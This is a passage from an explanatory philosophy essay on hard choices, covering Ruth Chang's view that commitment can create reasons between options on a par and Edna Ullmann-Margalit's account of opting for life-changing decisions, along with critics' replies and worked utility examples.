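Chang's 2009 paper presents the view as the solution to two puzzles about rational people. One is that Maya seems right to go on deliberating after her reasons have run out. She is sure enough that they don't favour either career, so checking them again would be pointless, yet it would be odd for her just to pick one. A diner who finds that chicken pot pie and roast squab are equally well supported, or on a par, can just pick. If reasons have run out in both cases, it is hard to see why Maya and the diner should behave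 so differently.

Chang's explanation is that Maya has begun a different kind of deliberation, in which she works out what to stand for. Careers usually have a lot to do with who someone is, and dinners usually don't, though they might for a chef. Chang rejects the more obvious explanation, that careers matter more than dinners. She argues that a decision's importance does not change how the reasons on each side compare, and that anything about the importance that did affect the comparison would already have been weighed.

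The puzzle may not need such an ambitious solution. People may dislike leaving large parts of their lives to chance, even when they have no better way to choose. That would fit Reuter and Messerli's finding about coin tosses and longer stays abroad. But Chang can explain that finding too, because a longer stay is more likely to shape who someone is.

The other puzzle is how a rational person can have any say in who she is. If Maya's reasons require her to do philosophy, she only recognises what they require and complies. If they permit either career and she tosses a coin, the outcome is left to chance. Yet people do seem to have some part in whether they become someone with most reason to spend Saturdays playing the harp or collecting stamps. Chang argues that they play this part in the choices that their given reasons leave open. Two people with the same given reasons might commit to different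 hobbies, and each would then have most reason to pursue her own.

Many philosophers would say that temperament and upbringing explain the difference, and that the will plays no part. Chang agrees that they explain much of it but finds it hard to believe that they explain all of it. Many people share this conviction, but it is not an argument, and readers who lack it will not think there is a second puzzle to solve.

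### Drifting

Maya does not have to commit. She might take the job at the law firm because it is easiest or because her parents would be pleased, without putting her will behind ease or her parents' approval. Chang calls this drifting, and writes in *Hard Choices* that "Law schools are populated with drifters." Ullmann-Margalit uses the same word for making a big decision without realizing it is big, whereas a drifter in Chang's sense chooses intentionally and may know exactly how much depends on the choice.

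Chang counts drifting as rational. Since the careers are on a par, Maya can take either without going against the balance of her given reasons, and nothing obliges her to create another reason. By drifting, she only passes up the chance to make it true, by her own will, that she has most reason to take one career rather than the other. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) distinguishes drifting from "plumping", which is selecting an option arbitrarily, for no reason. A drifter's choice has an explanation, such as fear of regret or the example of her friends, but it is not something she stands for.

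Drifting and committing can look the same to an observer, and even the person involved may mistake one for the other. Chang describes Jane, who thinks of herself as a free spirit and believes she has most reason to become a painter. Without realising it, Jane has put her will behind financial security, and in fact has most reason to become a banker. If people can be this unaware of their own commitments, someone who takes the safe job may have drifted into it or committed to safety without noticing. Chang's test of whether a commitment persists is whether the thing in question still strikes the person as a reason. Jane is so wrong about what matters to her that it is unclear how she could apply this test.

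### How choices change the chooser

By committing, Maya may change from someone for whom law and philosophy were on a par into someone with most reason to do philosophy. Chang calls this a change in Maya's normative character, which consists of the will-based reasons she has created for herself. Normative character differs from her personality and from her picture of herself, which may be as mistaken as Jane's. It also differs from her deepest self, since someone who moves to the countryside may keep all her principles and still become the sort of person who has good reason to spend an evening watching the sunset from the porch.

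Chang calls a change like Maya's choice-based transformation, because the choice itself brings it about. In event-based transformation, the change comes from something that happens after the choice. Her example is Mike May, who had an operation that restored part of his sight after 43 years of blindness. She thinks he was probably changed less by the decision to have the operation, or even by the experience of seeing, than by what followed from being able to see, such as learning new skills and watching a sunset with his wife. He also came to have less reason to read Braille and more reason to visit museums.

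The same career can change Maya in both ways. By committing to it, she changes her reasons before she attends a seminar. Ten years of seminars may then change her tastes, her friends and her idea of a good argument. If she had drifted into philosophy, those years might have changed her just as much, but the change would have happened to her rather than through her will. Chang distinguishes choosing in a "thin" sense, which a person does whenever she selects an option, from choosing in a "thick" sense, which she does only when she also puts her will behind it.

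When supporters of the AI charter say "We will become people who value this", they may be forecasting an event-based transformation or resolving on a choice-based one. On Chang's account, the resolution could settle the matter only if the given reasons for the charter and for the present system left the choice open.

Unlike Paul and Ullmann-Margalit, Chang believes that only choice-based transformation poses a real problem for standard theories of rational choice. Those theories assume that a person cannot give herself a reason to do something just by choosing it. Chang thinks a person can, when she chooses in the thick sense.

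Choice-based transformation can also be slight. Someone who finds a beach holiday and a mountain holiday on a par can commit to the beach and so become, to a small extent, a beach person. Maya's choice matters far more to her life, but committing to intellectual excitement adds only one reason to those she already had. Her love of teaching and her wish for security stay as they were. If philosophy eventually changes most of what she cares about, her years in the field will cause that change, since the commitment alone cannot.

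## Whether commitment can justify too much

Anyone who thinks people can create reasons by willing has to explain why they can't create reasons for whatever they like. In Chang's example, someone who chooses to jump off a cliff does not thereby gain a reason to jump. If she did, every choice would help to justify itself. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem, after the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. Chang thinks this problem is why most theories of rational choice assume that a choice cannot give someone a reason to make it.

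### The Mafioso

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen raised the most vivid version of the problem against Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant in tracing practical reasons to the will of a rational person making laws for herself. As Chang reports the objection, Korsgaard's view allows a Mafioso to will himself reasons to shoot the kneecaps off his rival. If reasons come only from the will, he could have most reason to shoot, all things considered, and not just some reason. Samuel Clarke made a similar complaint against Thomas Hobbes in the early eighteenth century.

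Kant answered that a rational will obeys certain formal laws, and that these permit only what morality permits. Chang thinks that this argument and later attempts to rescue it fail. Korsgaard has argued that nobody counts as acting unless principles such as Kant's Categorical Imperative guide her will. Chang replies that people can still ask what reason they have to act. Similarly, even if Rousseau was right that human beings can't help making invidious comparisons, it makes sense to ask what reason they have to make them. She concludes that the will needs a limit from outside itself.

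### What given reasons rule out

Chang thinks given reasons set that limit. The Mafioso has overwhelming given reasons not to shoot, and nothing he wills can reverse them. She compares given reasons to a wall that people have to work around because they can't will it away. How much the will can do depends on how the given reasons compare.

| How the given reasons compare | Example | Can the chooser create a reason? | Can it decide the choice? |
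|---|---|---|---|
| One option is better by a definite amount | Saving five lives or one, when only the number matters | No | No |
| One option is better by no definite amount | Giving a bonus to charity or buying a laptop, when charity has the stronger case | Yes | No |
| The options are equal | Two identical bowls of sorbet | No | No |
| The options are on a par | The same bonus, when neither use has the stronger case and they are not equal | Yes | Yes, if it is strong enough |

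In the first two rows, one option is clearly better. If only the number of lives matters, saving five is exactly five times as good as saving one, and Chang thinks the will can play no part in a comparison that exact. If moral goodness matters instead, saving five is still better, but no scale measures how much better.

In the laptop example, an employee ought to give her holiday bonus to Oxfam, but she takes a stand for having a slightly faster computer. The difference between the two options is inexact. According to Chang, the extra speed becomes a will-based reason and narrows the gap between them, but she still ought to give the money away. If the options had been on a par, the same act of will might have given her most reason to buy the laptop.

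The rule for equal options is more surprising, because one extra reason would seem to help most in a tie. In her 2013 paper, Chang says that reasons run out in two situations: when one option is better by no definite amount, and when a person has neither more, nor less, nor equal reason to take one option. A tie is neither of these. Equality is already a complete answer, so the shopper with her identical boxes can simply pick. Chang's 2020 paper sets a different condition, that no scale of units can measure the reasons. Some options might meet this condition and still be equally good. Chang presents it as a necessary condition, so meeting it doesn't settle whether the will could break such a tie.

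The Mafioso probably belongs in the second row, since Chang thinks very few considerations can be measured exactly. She accepts that by willing a reason to shoot, he has more reason to shoot than he had before, though he still ought not to. Having a reason, she says, is "a relatively cheap matter". This is uncomfortable because it means that a man who devotes himself to cruelty faces a slightly weaker case against cruelty than a man who has never considered it. Chang adds that there may be little difference between a reason that can't change the outcome and no reason at all, but then it is unclear why she should grant him one. Her 2009 view handles his case more simply, because on that view the will creates reasons only when given reasons leave the choice open.

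Chang's reply also depends on where given reasons come from. If they came entirely from the Mafioso's desires, they might favour the shooting, or leave open whether he should shoot and let his will decide. Chang prefers to say that given reasons rest on facts about what is good or bad, regardless of what anyone wants. Someone who accepts that already has an answer to the Mafioso, and hybrid voluntarism only has to avoid undermining it.

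The limit also depends on how the options really compare, and the chooser may be wrong about that. A Mafioso who sincerely thinks his honour is on a par with his rival's knees could perform the same act of will as Maya without creating any justification, and it might feel to him just like a successful commitment. Chang's limit separates good justifications from bad ones, but it does not help people tell which kind they have.

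### When the given reasons change

Suppose Maya has committed herself to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and the law firm then doubles its offer, making law the better career on her given reasons. The excitement may still count for something, but her commitment cannot outweigh the change, and she now has most reason to take the job. Chang says that given reasons take priority regardless of which came first, and that people put their will behind things all the time, not only after weighing their reasons has failed. If the firm had added only $1,000, the careers might have stayed on a par, and Maya's commitment could still have decided between them.

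If the firm keeps raising its offer by a dollar, law eventually becomes the better career on Maya's given reasons, and her commitment to philosophy can no longer prevail. If it prevailed right up to that point, a single dollar would switch what she has most reason to do from philosophy to law. This is a difficulty because Chang's own argument for parity assumed that one dollar could not turn a worse career into a better one.

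She could restrict that assumption to given reasons, or say that the edge of parity is too blurred for any particular dollar to make the difference. She could also say that a commitment counts for less as the rival option improves, so that over some range Maya's reasons, taken together, favour neither career. This last reply would remove the jump, but she would need to explain how strong a will-based reason is.

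### How strong a willed reason is

As Liberman and Schroeder (2015) point out in *Commitment*, reasons matter because of how they balance, so anyone who explains choices in terms of reasons has to worry about their weight. Chang leaves open how a will-based reason compares with given ones, calling this a "substantive question", but she thinks it adds something. In her 2020 paper, she says that someone with both a given and a will-based reason to lose ten pounds has greater reason to do so than someone with only the given one.

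Parity makes the question more pressing. Options on a par stay on a par when one is slightly improved, which is why an extra $1,000 did not make law the better career. If Maya's commitment is to give her most reason to do philosophy, it must strengthen the case for philosophy more than the raise strengthened the case for law, and we need an explanation of why it is that strong.

The strength might come from the feature she wills. Intellectual excitement is a weighty consideration, so a commitment to it would be weighty too. But Chang also allows a man to make a reason out of his cousin's whim that he join the circus, and a whim has hardly any weight.

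If the strength of a willed reason depends on how wholeheartedly a person wills it, fanatics have the strongest reasons of anyone, at least among options that are on a par. If people instead will the strength along with the reason, Maya can give her excitement as much weight as she needs. That would bring back a smaller version of bootstrapping. She could not justify kneecapping anyone, but she could make whichever career she fancied the one she had most reason to choose. Chang might reply that this does no harm, because Maya's given reasons already permitted both careers. But having "most reason" to choose a career would then mean much less than it seems to.

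### Reasons the chooser can cancel

If Maya has a reason to do something, she should be open to criticism for ignoring it. Chang agrees, and says this applies equally to reasons people create. Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, argues that Chang's account cannot explain by itself how a commitment can be an act of will and also leave a person open to such criticism. Suppose Maya has committed herself to philosophy and stays in bed on the morning of a seminar. She may have ignored her reason to go, or she may have stopped willing it, in which case she no longer had a reason to ignore. If her reason depends on her will, it is hard to see how she could ever fail to act on it.

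Chang, in *3 Dogmas of Normativity*, answers a closely related worry with the case of someone who plans to become a philosopher. He has a passion for the subject, it would make his life go well, and he has committed himself to its satisfactions. Then he develops long-term depression. He loses the passion, the work becomes bad for him, and he cannot keep up the commitment because all such work seems pointless. All three reasons are gone, yet nobody would say the first two had never been binding. So a reason can bind someone even though changed circumstances could destroy it.

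People can also get rid of given reasons on purpose. The philosopher in Chang's example could spend his evenings with an environmental group until a new passion replaced the old one. Chang then imagines a pill that removes a desire instantly. Such a pill would not show that desire-based reasons had never bound anyone, and she doubts that the one extra step of swallowing it could matter so much.

The pill example is a good reply to the claim that binding reasons must be permanent, but it helps less with Maya's seminar. Taking a pill and staying in bed are separate acts, so an observer could tell whether she had ignored her reason or removed it, whereas withdrawing a commitment need not involve any separate act. Chang could point out that people are often committed to things without realising it, as Jane was to financial security. If Maya stays in bed and feels she has let herself down, she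 is probably still committed and has failed to act on her reason. But the more a commitment can persist without her noticing, the less plausible it is that she controls it directly.

In *On Three Dogmas of Normativity*, Pettit (2023) agrees with Chang that options can be on a par and that nothing is good or right except in some particular respect. But he rejects her claim that some reasons are under people's direct control.

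Pettit starts from people's need to rely on one another. If someone says the evidence suggests that she wants to help, she can later plead that she misread her own mind. She gives up that excuse if she says instead that helping would be fair, so others have better grounds to trust her. Over time, people who speak for themselves in this way build up a self that both they and others rely on. This self shapes how they rank their values. But they never set out to make it, and Pettit thinks they surely can't withdraw from it at will, just as someone may be able to enter a space but not leave it. He therefore rejects the label "will-based", and also denies that standing behind such a self plays the same role in justifying action as a value.

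Chang could reply that this self is not what she means by the will, since Jane's picture of herself as a free spirit conflicted with what she had put her will behind. But Pettit's account fits a long career better than Chang's. After ten years of telling students and colleagues what she stands for, Maya would find it very hard to stop caring about philosophy "in the next moment", and people in general may have the least power to cancel the commitments that hold them most firmly.

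### Triggering a reason

The philosopher David Enoch allows that acts of will can affect people's reasons, but only in the way that a promise does. As Chang describes this kind of view, an existing principle or value explains why the act gives someone a reason. In Maya's case, the principle might be that someone who has committed to one of several permissible projects has a reason to follow through. She would trigger a reason without creating one from nothing. The principle would give the Mafioso no such reason, since it covers only permissible projects.

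Chang objects that promising gives people no special control over their reasons, and this objection applies to every reason people trigger. Someone who promises can give herself a reason just by speaking, but so can someone who shouts insults and then has reason to apologise. Promising also gives her more things she could have reason to do, but so does having a baby.

Enoch can accept all of this. Chang has shown that people who only trigger reasons have no special control over them, but not that anyone does. Her earlier argument that no believable principle could reward people for trying to create reasons doesn't help either, because a principle about following through on projects doesn't depend on whether Maya was trying to create a reason.

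Raz explains promising in a similar way. On his view, as Chang reports it, people have the power to bind themselves because it is good, all things considered, that they have it. She objects that nobody can know in advance how people will use the power, and that they might abuse it so badly that having it would not be good. By Raz's test, they would then not have the power. The objection has some force, but it would apply equally to any claim that an institution is good on the whole. Raz also accepts that promises produce reasons in the ordinary way, so his account gives Chang none of the control she wants.

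### Choosing without a further reason

Raz gives the will an even smaller role when Maya chooses between careers. Reasons make both careers eligible, and her will settles which one she takes without adding to the case for it. Chang replies that two eligible options can still leave room for further reasons that the chooser creates. This shows that the two views are compatible up to a point, but not that the further reasons exist.

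Chang turns to what she calls explanatory shortfall. Reasonable people disagree about whether Jane has most reason to become a painter or a banker. If all reasons are given, and they favour banking, the people who favour painting have made a mistake. When Jane asks why banking is better supported, the answer may have to be "That's just how things are." Chang thinks Jane deserves a fuller explanation. On Chang's account, Jane's given reasons are on a par, and she has most reason to be a banker because she has put her will behind financial security. People who disagree about her career are each imagining what they would stand for in her place.

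This is a good explanation of why Jane has most reason to be a banker, if she does. But Raz can deny that she does. On his view, both careers are eligible, her friends disagree because they would choose differently, and there is no further fact about which career is better supported. His view leaves something unexplained only if we assume that hard cases have a best-supported option.

Chang finds that picture of a rational person unattractive. She writes that people who only recognise and respond to reasons are following a script, and are in a sense "slaves to our reasons". By that standard, she adds, an AI system with a large enough database of reasons and appropriate responses might count as a rational agent. Her complaint is fair against anyone who thinks reasons always determine a single answer. It doesn't apply to Raz, because on his view reasons don't settle the choice whenever several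 options are eligible, and Jane has to choose for herself.

Jason Kay rejects Chang's kind of view in *The Normative Insignificance of the Will* (2025). He accepts that a gardener's commitment to gardening has some practical upshot, but denies that it directly gives her a further reason to garden, or that the will has any such power. Critics who agree with him still have to say what the upshot is. Perhaps the gardener has bought tools, joined an allotment society and learned to enjoy weeding, all of which affect her given reasons, and her commitment also makes her more likely to garden on a wet Saturday. On this account, when she says she is committed to gardening, she is reporting what she has settled on and how firmly, which adds nothing to the case for gardening.

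Chang would ask these critics to compare the committed gardener with a neighbour who drifted into gardening and has the same tools, friends and pleasures. Chang thinks the committed gardener has more reason to garden, while the critics will say she only has more resolve. Neither side has an argument that would persuade the other, but the critics' account is simpler, because everyone already agrees that people differ in resolve. Chang's best remaining evidence is that people who commit to something believe they are making it matter, which on the critics' view is a mistake.

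If the critics are right, Maya can still choose philosophy, and do it wholeheartedly. Her given reasons permitted either career, so she made no mistake and didn't need to toss a coin. In a few years she may have most reason to stay, because of the students who depend on her and the skills she has acquired. But when her parents ask why philosophy was the better choice, she can't cite her decision to stand for intellectual excitement, because that decision added nothing to the case for philosophy. Citizens who voted for the AI charter because they had resolved to value it would be in the same position. If their given reasons had left the choice open, they could defend their votes as permissible, but they couldn't tell a neighbour on the losing side that their resolution had made the charter the better choice.

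## Opting: decisions that replace the standard they are judged by

Maya's commitment gives her at most one new reason, but opting, as Ullmann-Margalit describes it, changes many of a person's values at once. Hardly anyone doubts that large decisions can do this, so the debate about opting is over whether a person can make such a decision rationally.

### What counts as opting

Ullmann-Margalit thinks opting is rare, and that someone could live a whole life without doing it. To count, a decision must have four features.

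An opting decision must transform the person who makes it. Ullmann-Margalit first describes this transformation with loose phrases such as "life project" and "inner core", then replaces them with a condition a decision theorist could use, that the options must be likely to have a significant effect on the person's beliefs and utilities. Every choice changes people a little, and the changes add up as they get older, but opting involves a sharper break. The person must also bring about the break by choosing, so a car accident or a death in the family doesn't count as opting, even though it can change someone just as much.

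The decision must also be irrevocable. Strictly speaking, every act is, since someone who has raised her arm can lower it but can't make it true that she never raised it. Usually, though, people can apologise, pay compensation or retreat, with some loss. After a certain point, an opter either can't turn back or would lose far too much by doing so. Ullmann-Margalit adds that going back may not even make sense once the person has changed. An emigrant can buy a ticket home, but she will arrive with the values she acquired abroad. She can wish she were her old self, but she can't make it happen. This may not always hold, because some people who return do slip back into their old tastes.

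Opting also requires awareness, which Ullmann-Margalit defines as a pair of beliefs. The person believes (a) that she has a genuine choice between at least two viable alternatives, and (b) that the choice will change her core and that she can't revoke it.

Finally, the rejected option keeps what Ullmann-Margalit calls a "shadow presence". People can usually tell their life story without listing the jobs they didn't apply for. But if a child with the talent to become either a concert pianist or a mathematician chooses the piano, the mathematics she never did may become a yardstick for whether her life has been a success. Ullmann-Margalit allows that this feature may follow from the other three.

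Her examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved; the biblical Ruth, who committed herself to staying with her mother-in-law; and people who defected from the Eastern bloc. Unlike the pianist, who chooses between two new lives, a would-be defector can keep the life he already has. Even if he stays, that life may not be quite the same, because he has now turned down a chance to leave it.

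### Converting and drifting

Ullmann-Margalit offers these examples tentatively, because an observer can't always tell whether someone has opted. That depends on what the person believed at the time. If she lacked belief (a), she was converting, and if she lacked belief (b), she was drifting.

| | (a) Believes she has a genuine choice | (b) Believes the step is big and irrevocable | Ullmann-Margalit's examples |
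|---|---|---|---|
| Opting | Yes | Yes | Edward VIII, Anna Karenina |
| Converting | No | Yes | St Paul, and probably Tolstoy and the Apostles |
| Drifting | Yes | No | Effi Briest, many careers in crime |

A convert knows that his life is about to change but feels that he has no choice. He also condemns the life he is leaving, whereas an opter may turn down his old life without condemning it. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy, when he went to live as a peasant, and the Apostles, when they left their families to follow Jesus, felt they had no choice and condemned their old lives. She also recognizes non-religious conversions, quoting William James on those brought on by love, ambition, revenge and patriotic devotion, and adding conversions to and from communism.

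Not everyone who changes religion converts in this sense. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers, and Abraham Mendelssohn did so to give his children more opportunities. Ullmann-Margalit thinks such cases may be ordinary decisions, or sometimes cases of opting. Pascal's Wager, the argument that believing in God is the better bet, is an attempt to reason unbelievers into opting for Catholicism.

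Opting differs from conversion mainly in the role of reasons. Ullmann-Margalit expects reasons to guide an opter, while causes and motives usually influence a convert more than reasons do. It therefore makes sense to ask whether an opter chose rationally, but the question hardly applies to St Paul on the road to Damascus.

A convert can feel compelled without anyone having compelled him. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, blurs this distinction by describing a convert as "coercively moved" into a new outlook. Ji's main concern is that AI advice can make drifting or converting look like opting. A student who accepts the top career on a ranked list seems to have made a large decision for herself, but the ranking may already have determined which futures she considered realistic. Ullmann-Margalit's definition supports part of this worry, because it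 depends on what the student believed about her situation, not on how many options she saw.

A drifter knows that she is making decisions but doesn't see that any of them is big. It becomes clear only in retrospect that a series of small steps fixed the shape of her life. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, whom Ullmann-Margalit quotes, found that people can become locked into a marriage or a career without ever definitely deciding on it, and report that many lawbreakers reach a life of crime the same way. Ullmann-Margalit also compares two unfaithful wives in nineteenth-century novels. Effi Briest drifts into a brief affair that later ruins her, while Anna Karenina opts for hers. Ullmann-Margalit thinks a drifter may be deceiving herself when she ignores signs that are plain to any informed observer.

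She ends her essay by speculating that people find opting hard to face and try to avoid it. They may pretend the decision is ordinary, or dwell on one option until it seems inevitable, so that they feel like converts. If she is right, pure cases of opting will be even rarer than the decisions that call for it.

### What changes in a rationality base

Ullmann-Margalit imagines an opter who, with so much at stake, decides as carefully as anyone could. He gathers the facts, makes sure his desires are consistent, and considers what he now believes about his future under each option. But some time after he opts, his beliefs and desires have changed, and with them his rationality base.

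A rationality base can change at three levels. The top level consists of general principles of rationality, such as the rule that people should maximise expected utility. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, thought that scientific revolutions could involve changes at this level, but an opter can keep all her general principles.

At the bottom are the particular probabilities and utilities that go into the calculation. These change all the time, and decision theorists can often calculate how. Suppose Irina, who is thinking of emigrating, puts her chance of keeping her present job at 90 per cent if her firm is sound and 30 per cent if it is in trouble. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is in trouble, so her overall chance of keeping the job is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Then she sees some worrying accounts and raises the chance of trouble to 50 per cent. By a rule that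 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, her new probability for any proposition A is

P_new(A) = Σ P_new(Eᵢ) × P_old(A | Eᵢ)

where the Eᵢ are the possibilities whose probabilities the evidence changed directly, here that the firm is sound and that it is in trouble. Her chance of keeping the job is now 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. She has changed her mind about the firm but not about how its health affects her job, so she can work out her new beliefs from her old ones.

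Opting changes the level in between, the way a person comes to assign probabilities and utilities. After ten years abroad, Irina may no longer think that silence at dinner means the guests are bored, or that grown children who move away have abandoned their parents. Many of her probabilities and utilities will have changed at once, along with the connections between them. The rule above no longer helps her, because it relies on the old connections. Ullmann-Margalit compares the change to a gestalt switch, such as suddenly seeing two faces in a drawing of a vase.

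Irina therefore has to choose between standards she can't yet know, from within what Ullmann-Margalit calls "the prison of his present rationality base". Ullmann-Margalit argues that the usual notion of rational choice does not cover this kind of choice.

The contrast between the levels is less sharp in practice. Irina could ask earlier emigrants how their outlook changed, and she would learn something from their answers, even if she couldn't calculate her future values from them. If the argument rested entirely on ignorance, better evidence would gradually weaken it.

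### The reluctant father

In Ullmann-Margalit's story from *Big Decisions*, the man who feared becoming boring already had the evidence he needed about how he would change. Some invented utilities make his difficulty easier to see.

| | Stay childless | Have a child |
|---|---|---|
| By his values before the choice | 7 | 4 |
| By the values he would have as a father | 3 | 8 |

A man is deciding whether to have a child. Staying childless is better by 3 under the values he has now, but having a child is better by 5 under the values he would have as a father. He can know in advance how each option scores under both sets of values and still not know which set to use.

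He might try adding the numbers for each option, which would give 12 for having a child and 10 for staying childless. But the size of a unit of utility is arbitrary. If he doubles both numbers for his present values, every choice he would make by those values stays the same, yet the totals become 16 for having a child and 17 for staying childless, so the answer reverses. To add the numbers, he needs an exchange rate between the two sets of values, and neither set supplies one.

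His later approval can't show that he chose correctly either, because he would have approved of whichever choice he made. As a father, he now values fatherhood at 8 and childlessness at 3, so he is glad he had the child. If he had stayed childless and kept his old values, he would have been glad of that too.

Perhaps he should ask which values he would rather have. Ullmann-Margalit thinks such second-order preferences, preferences about one's own preferences, are crucial to understanding the story. They also reverse. Beforehand he did not want a father's preferences, and afterwards he seems to have approved of having them.

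The argument need not raise a doubt about whether the earlier and later values belong to the same person, although Ben-Menahem takes it to do so. Ullmann-Margalit says she is concerned with "personality identity", as distinct from the personal identity that Derek Parfit wrote about. The father is the same man throughout, and his problem arises because his values change.

### Choosing a framework

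In her 2006 paper, which Ben-Menahem quotes, Ullmann-Margalit also argues that people always give reasons from within some framework, so they can't use reasons to justify the framework itself. For example, nobody can justify deductive logic except by deduction, and moral reasons can't justify being moral to someone who does not already accept them. She concludes that people make their most basic choices "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons". She and Morgenbesser had ended their 1977 paper with a similar suggestion, that picking may lie at the core of what people are.

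The comparison with picking is only partly right, because the reluctant father has strong reasons on both sides, each backed by a different set of values.

The framework argument also differs from the argument about rationality bases because it concerns general principles, such as deduction and morality. Ullmann-Margalit's earlier essay allowed an opter to keep all of those. Irina will go on reasoning logically and keeping her promises wherever she lives. The framework argument better fits the parable of Heracles at the crossroads, cited in the 2006 paper, in which Heracles must choose between Virtue and Vice. To apply the argument to emigration or parenthood, Ullmann-Margalit would have to count a person's whole outlook as a framework and show that no part of it gives the person a reason to change the rest.

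### Chang's replies

Chang doesn't think changing values are a problem for standard theories of rational choice. In one well-known case, Ulysses knows that the sirens' song will make him want to steer onto the rocks, so he arranges to be unable to act on that desire. His choice is easy to explain because the desire will be irrational. Another well-known case, Parfit's young Russian nobleman, is a closer match. He is a socialist who wants to give his future wealth to the peasants, but he expects to become a conservative who would rather keep it. He signs a contract that only his wife can revoke, and asks her never to do so. Parfit seems to treat the young socialist as the nobleman's real self. Chang accepts that nobody can say this about parenthood, because the childless person is no more real than the parent.

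She suggests instead that people should choose by their present preferences, after taking into account how those preferences may change. Someone who dreads having a child might learn that she would probably be ecstatic afterwards. This could make her want to take the risk, or it might only weaken her preference for staying childless. How much this prediction should count depends on what she is like now, for instance whether she is cautious or a daredevil.

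Under this rule, the reluctant father should stay childless, since he already knows he would be happy and we can suppose that his 7 and 4 take this into account. But this answer depends entirely on his present values, which also determine how much his future happiness should count. Chang proposes the rule as a possible default, and doesn't explain why his values when he decides should override those of his later self, who has to live with the decision.

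Chang also suggests a "master" utility function, meaning the preferences that an ideal version of the person would have if he knew every relevant fact about his present and future. If this function ranked the values he would have as a father above his current ones, he should have the child even though he does not want one now. So the two proposals can lead to opposite conclusions about what the same man should do.

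With a master ranking, the father could calculate what to do. Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argues in *Difficult Choices* that rational choice theory can account only for difficulties of calculation, because if the aim is to maximise some value, the only hard part can be working out which option does so. But the father already has the relevant facts and lacks a way to weigh lively company against devotion to a child. An ideal self who knew more facts would still need a way to weigh the two.

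Chang suggests that well-being could decide. Sunstein develops a similar idea in *Deciding to Opt* (2023). He agrees that opting seriously challenges decision theory if theorists look only at preferences. He thinks the opter should ask what would make her life better, which means deciding what welfare is. Sunstein considers pleasure, a sense of purpose, and "psychological richness", which comes from varied experiences, including ones that change a person's values.

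This reply is more promising, because a person's life might go better or worse regardless of what she wants. It also gives weight to the father's happiness. But he might disagree with his earlier self about welfare too. Before the choice he might have thought that variety mattered most, and afterwards purpose. If psychological richness is part of welfare, people even have some reason to opt just because opting changes them, and a man who likes himself as he is may not accept that. Sunstein concedes that the question about welfare may be hard, but thinks it is the right one to ask.

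Finally, Chang suggests waiting, or breaking the decision into smaller ones, as Ullmann-Margalit also recommends where possible. But nobody can have a child provisionally, and waiting long enough amounts to deciding against having one.

Chang argues that standard theories are safe until someone shows that these approaches fail. She is right that changing values do not make rational choice impossible, since a theorist can always add a rule about whose values count. But there are several such rules, they give different results in the father's case, and he needs a reason to follow one of them. In a footnote, Chang says that two conflicting rankings can both be rational if they are on a par. In that case, the father might settle the matter by committing himself to some feature of fatherhood, which would make his problem a version of Maya's.

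### Values as axioms

Ben-Menahem directs her main criticism at the framework argument. She agrees that people often make big decisions without much reasoning, but denies that they logically have to. The framework argument treats a person's values as a deductive system, with a few axioms that nothing else in the system can prove. In her view, people's beliefs and values have no such structure. There isn't even a settled way of counting them, and people are often wrong about which of their convictions are most fundamental.

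She thinks people revise their values more the way scientists revise theories, by seeing what follows from them. Someone who enjoys meat might learn how much environmental damage cattle farming does and become a vegetarian. If he grew up in a religion that demands animal sacrifice, he might later leave it for the same kind of reason. Each step could be rational, even though he would end up with a very different outlook. Axioms can be revised this way too. Mathematicians worried for centuries about whether Euclid's parallel postulate was an independent assumption, and their doubts eventually led to non-Euclidean geometry.

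This is a strong reply to the claim that nobody can have reasons for changing a basic value. But its best examples concern people who have already seen where their values lead, such as those Ben-Menahem mentions who lost faith in communism or in kibbutz life after discovering the results. The reluctant father has to decide before he has lived with any results, and he will judge them by different values when they come. Ullmann-Margalit might also dispute the communist example, because she thinks leaving communism can be a conversion, in which reasons need not play the main part.

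Ben-Menahem also draws on the philosopher Hili Razinsky, who holds that ambivalence is a normal part of rational belief. People doubt what they believe and also doubt their doubts. On this view, a big change may begin with a conflict that was there all along, and it need not involve a sudden break between an old self and a new one. Ben-Menahem sees a hint of this in Ullmann-Margalit's image of a lingering shadow.

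If the reluctant father had secretly envied his boring friends, his new values would have grown out of something he already cared about, and he would have had some basis for comparing the options. But Ben-Menahem presents ambivalence as only a partial explanation, which fits some cases better than others. It would not explain the reversal of values in a man who had felt no such envy.

### Reasonable opting

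Ullmann-Margalit doubts that there is a rational way to opt, but she does not conclude that opters are irrational, because a person can only be irrational about something if there is a rational way to do it. She also distinguishes three senses of "rational": optimal, reasonable, and merely not mad. Her argument concerns the strongest sense. If no option is optimal by a standard that survives the choice, an opter may still choose reasonably and certainly needn't be mad.

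She suggests that people take smaller, reversible steps when they can, but otherwise leaves open what reasonable opting would involve. Oxford University Press still described the question as open in 2021. Her argument does allow for some standards. Suppose the reluctant father could also have a child with a partner he dislikes, and this option scores 1 by his present values and 2 by a father's. It ranks last by both sets of values, so he has good reason to rule it out without deciding which set should prevail. He can also check his facts and make sure he is not drifting or talking himself into a conversion. These standards may leave him with more than one reasonable option, and they help less when he can't predict his future values.

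Some people Ullmann-Margalit asked would reject even this much deliberation. They thought it wrong to be rational about the biggest decisions and felt that, after some initial fact-finding, they ought to follow their instincts. In a footnote to *Big Decisions*, she repeats a story about Phoebe Ellsworth, who was using one of Janis's balance sheets to decide whether to move to another university. Halfway through, Ellsworth realised that it was "not coming out right" and that she would have to find more pluses for the other side. She could learn from her gut feeling what she wanted at the time, but not whether she would still want it after she had moved.

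### How people make these decisions

In 1984, Ullmann-Margalit had heard that people take less care over big decisions than over ordinary ones, but she didn't know whether to believe it. There is now better evidence. *How people make the most important decisions in their lives* (Hechtlinger, Hertwig and Schulze, 2025) reports five studies of decisions such as migration, divorce and changing careers in Britain, the United States, Germany, India and Nigeria. In all five countries, people relied mainly on simple strategies, and those who did were as satisfied with the outcomes as those who had deliberated in more complex ways.

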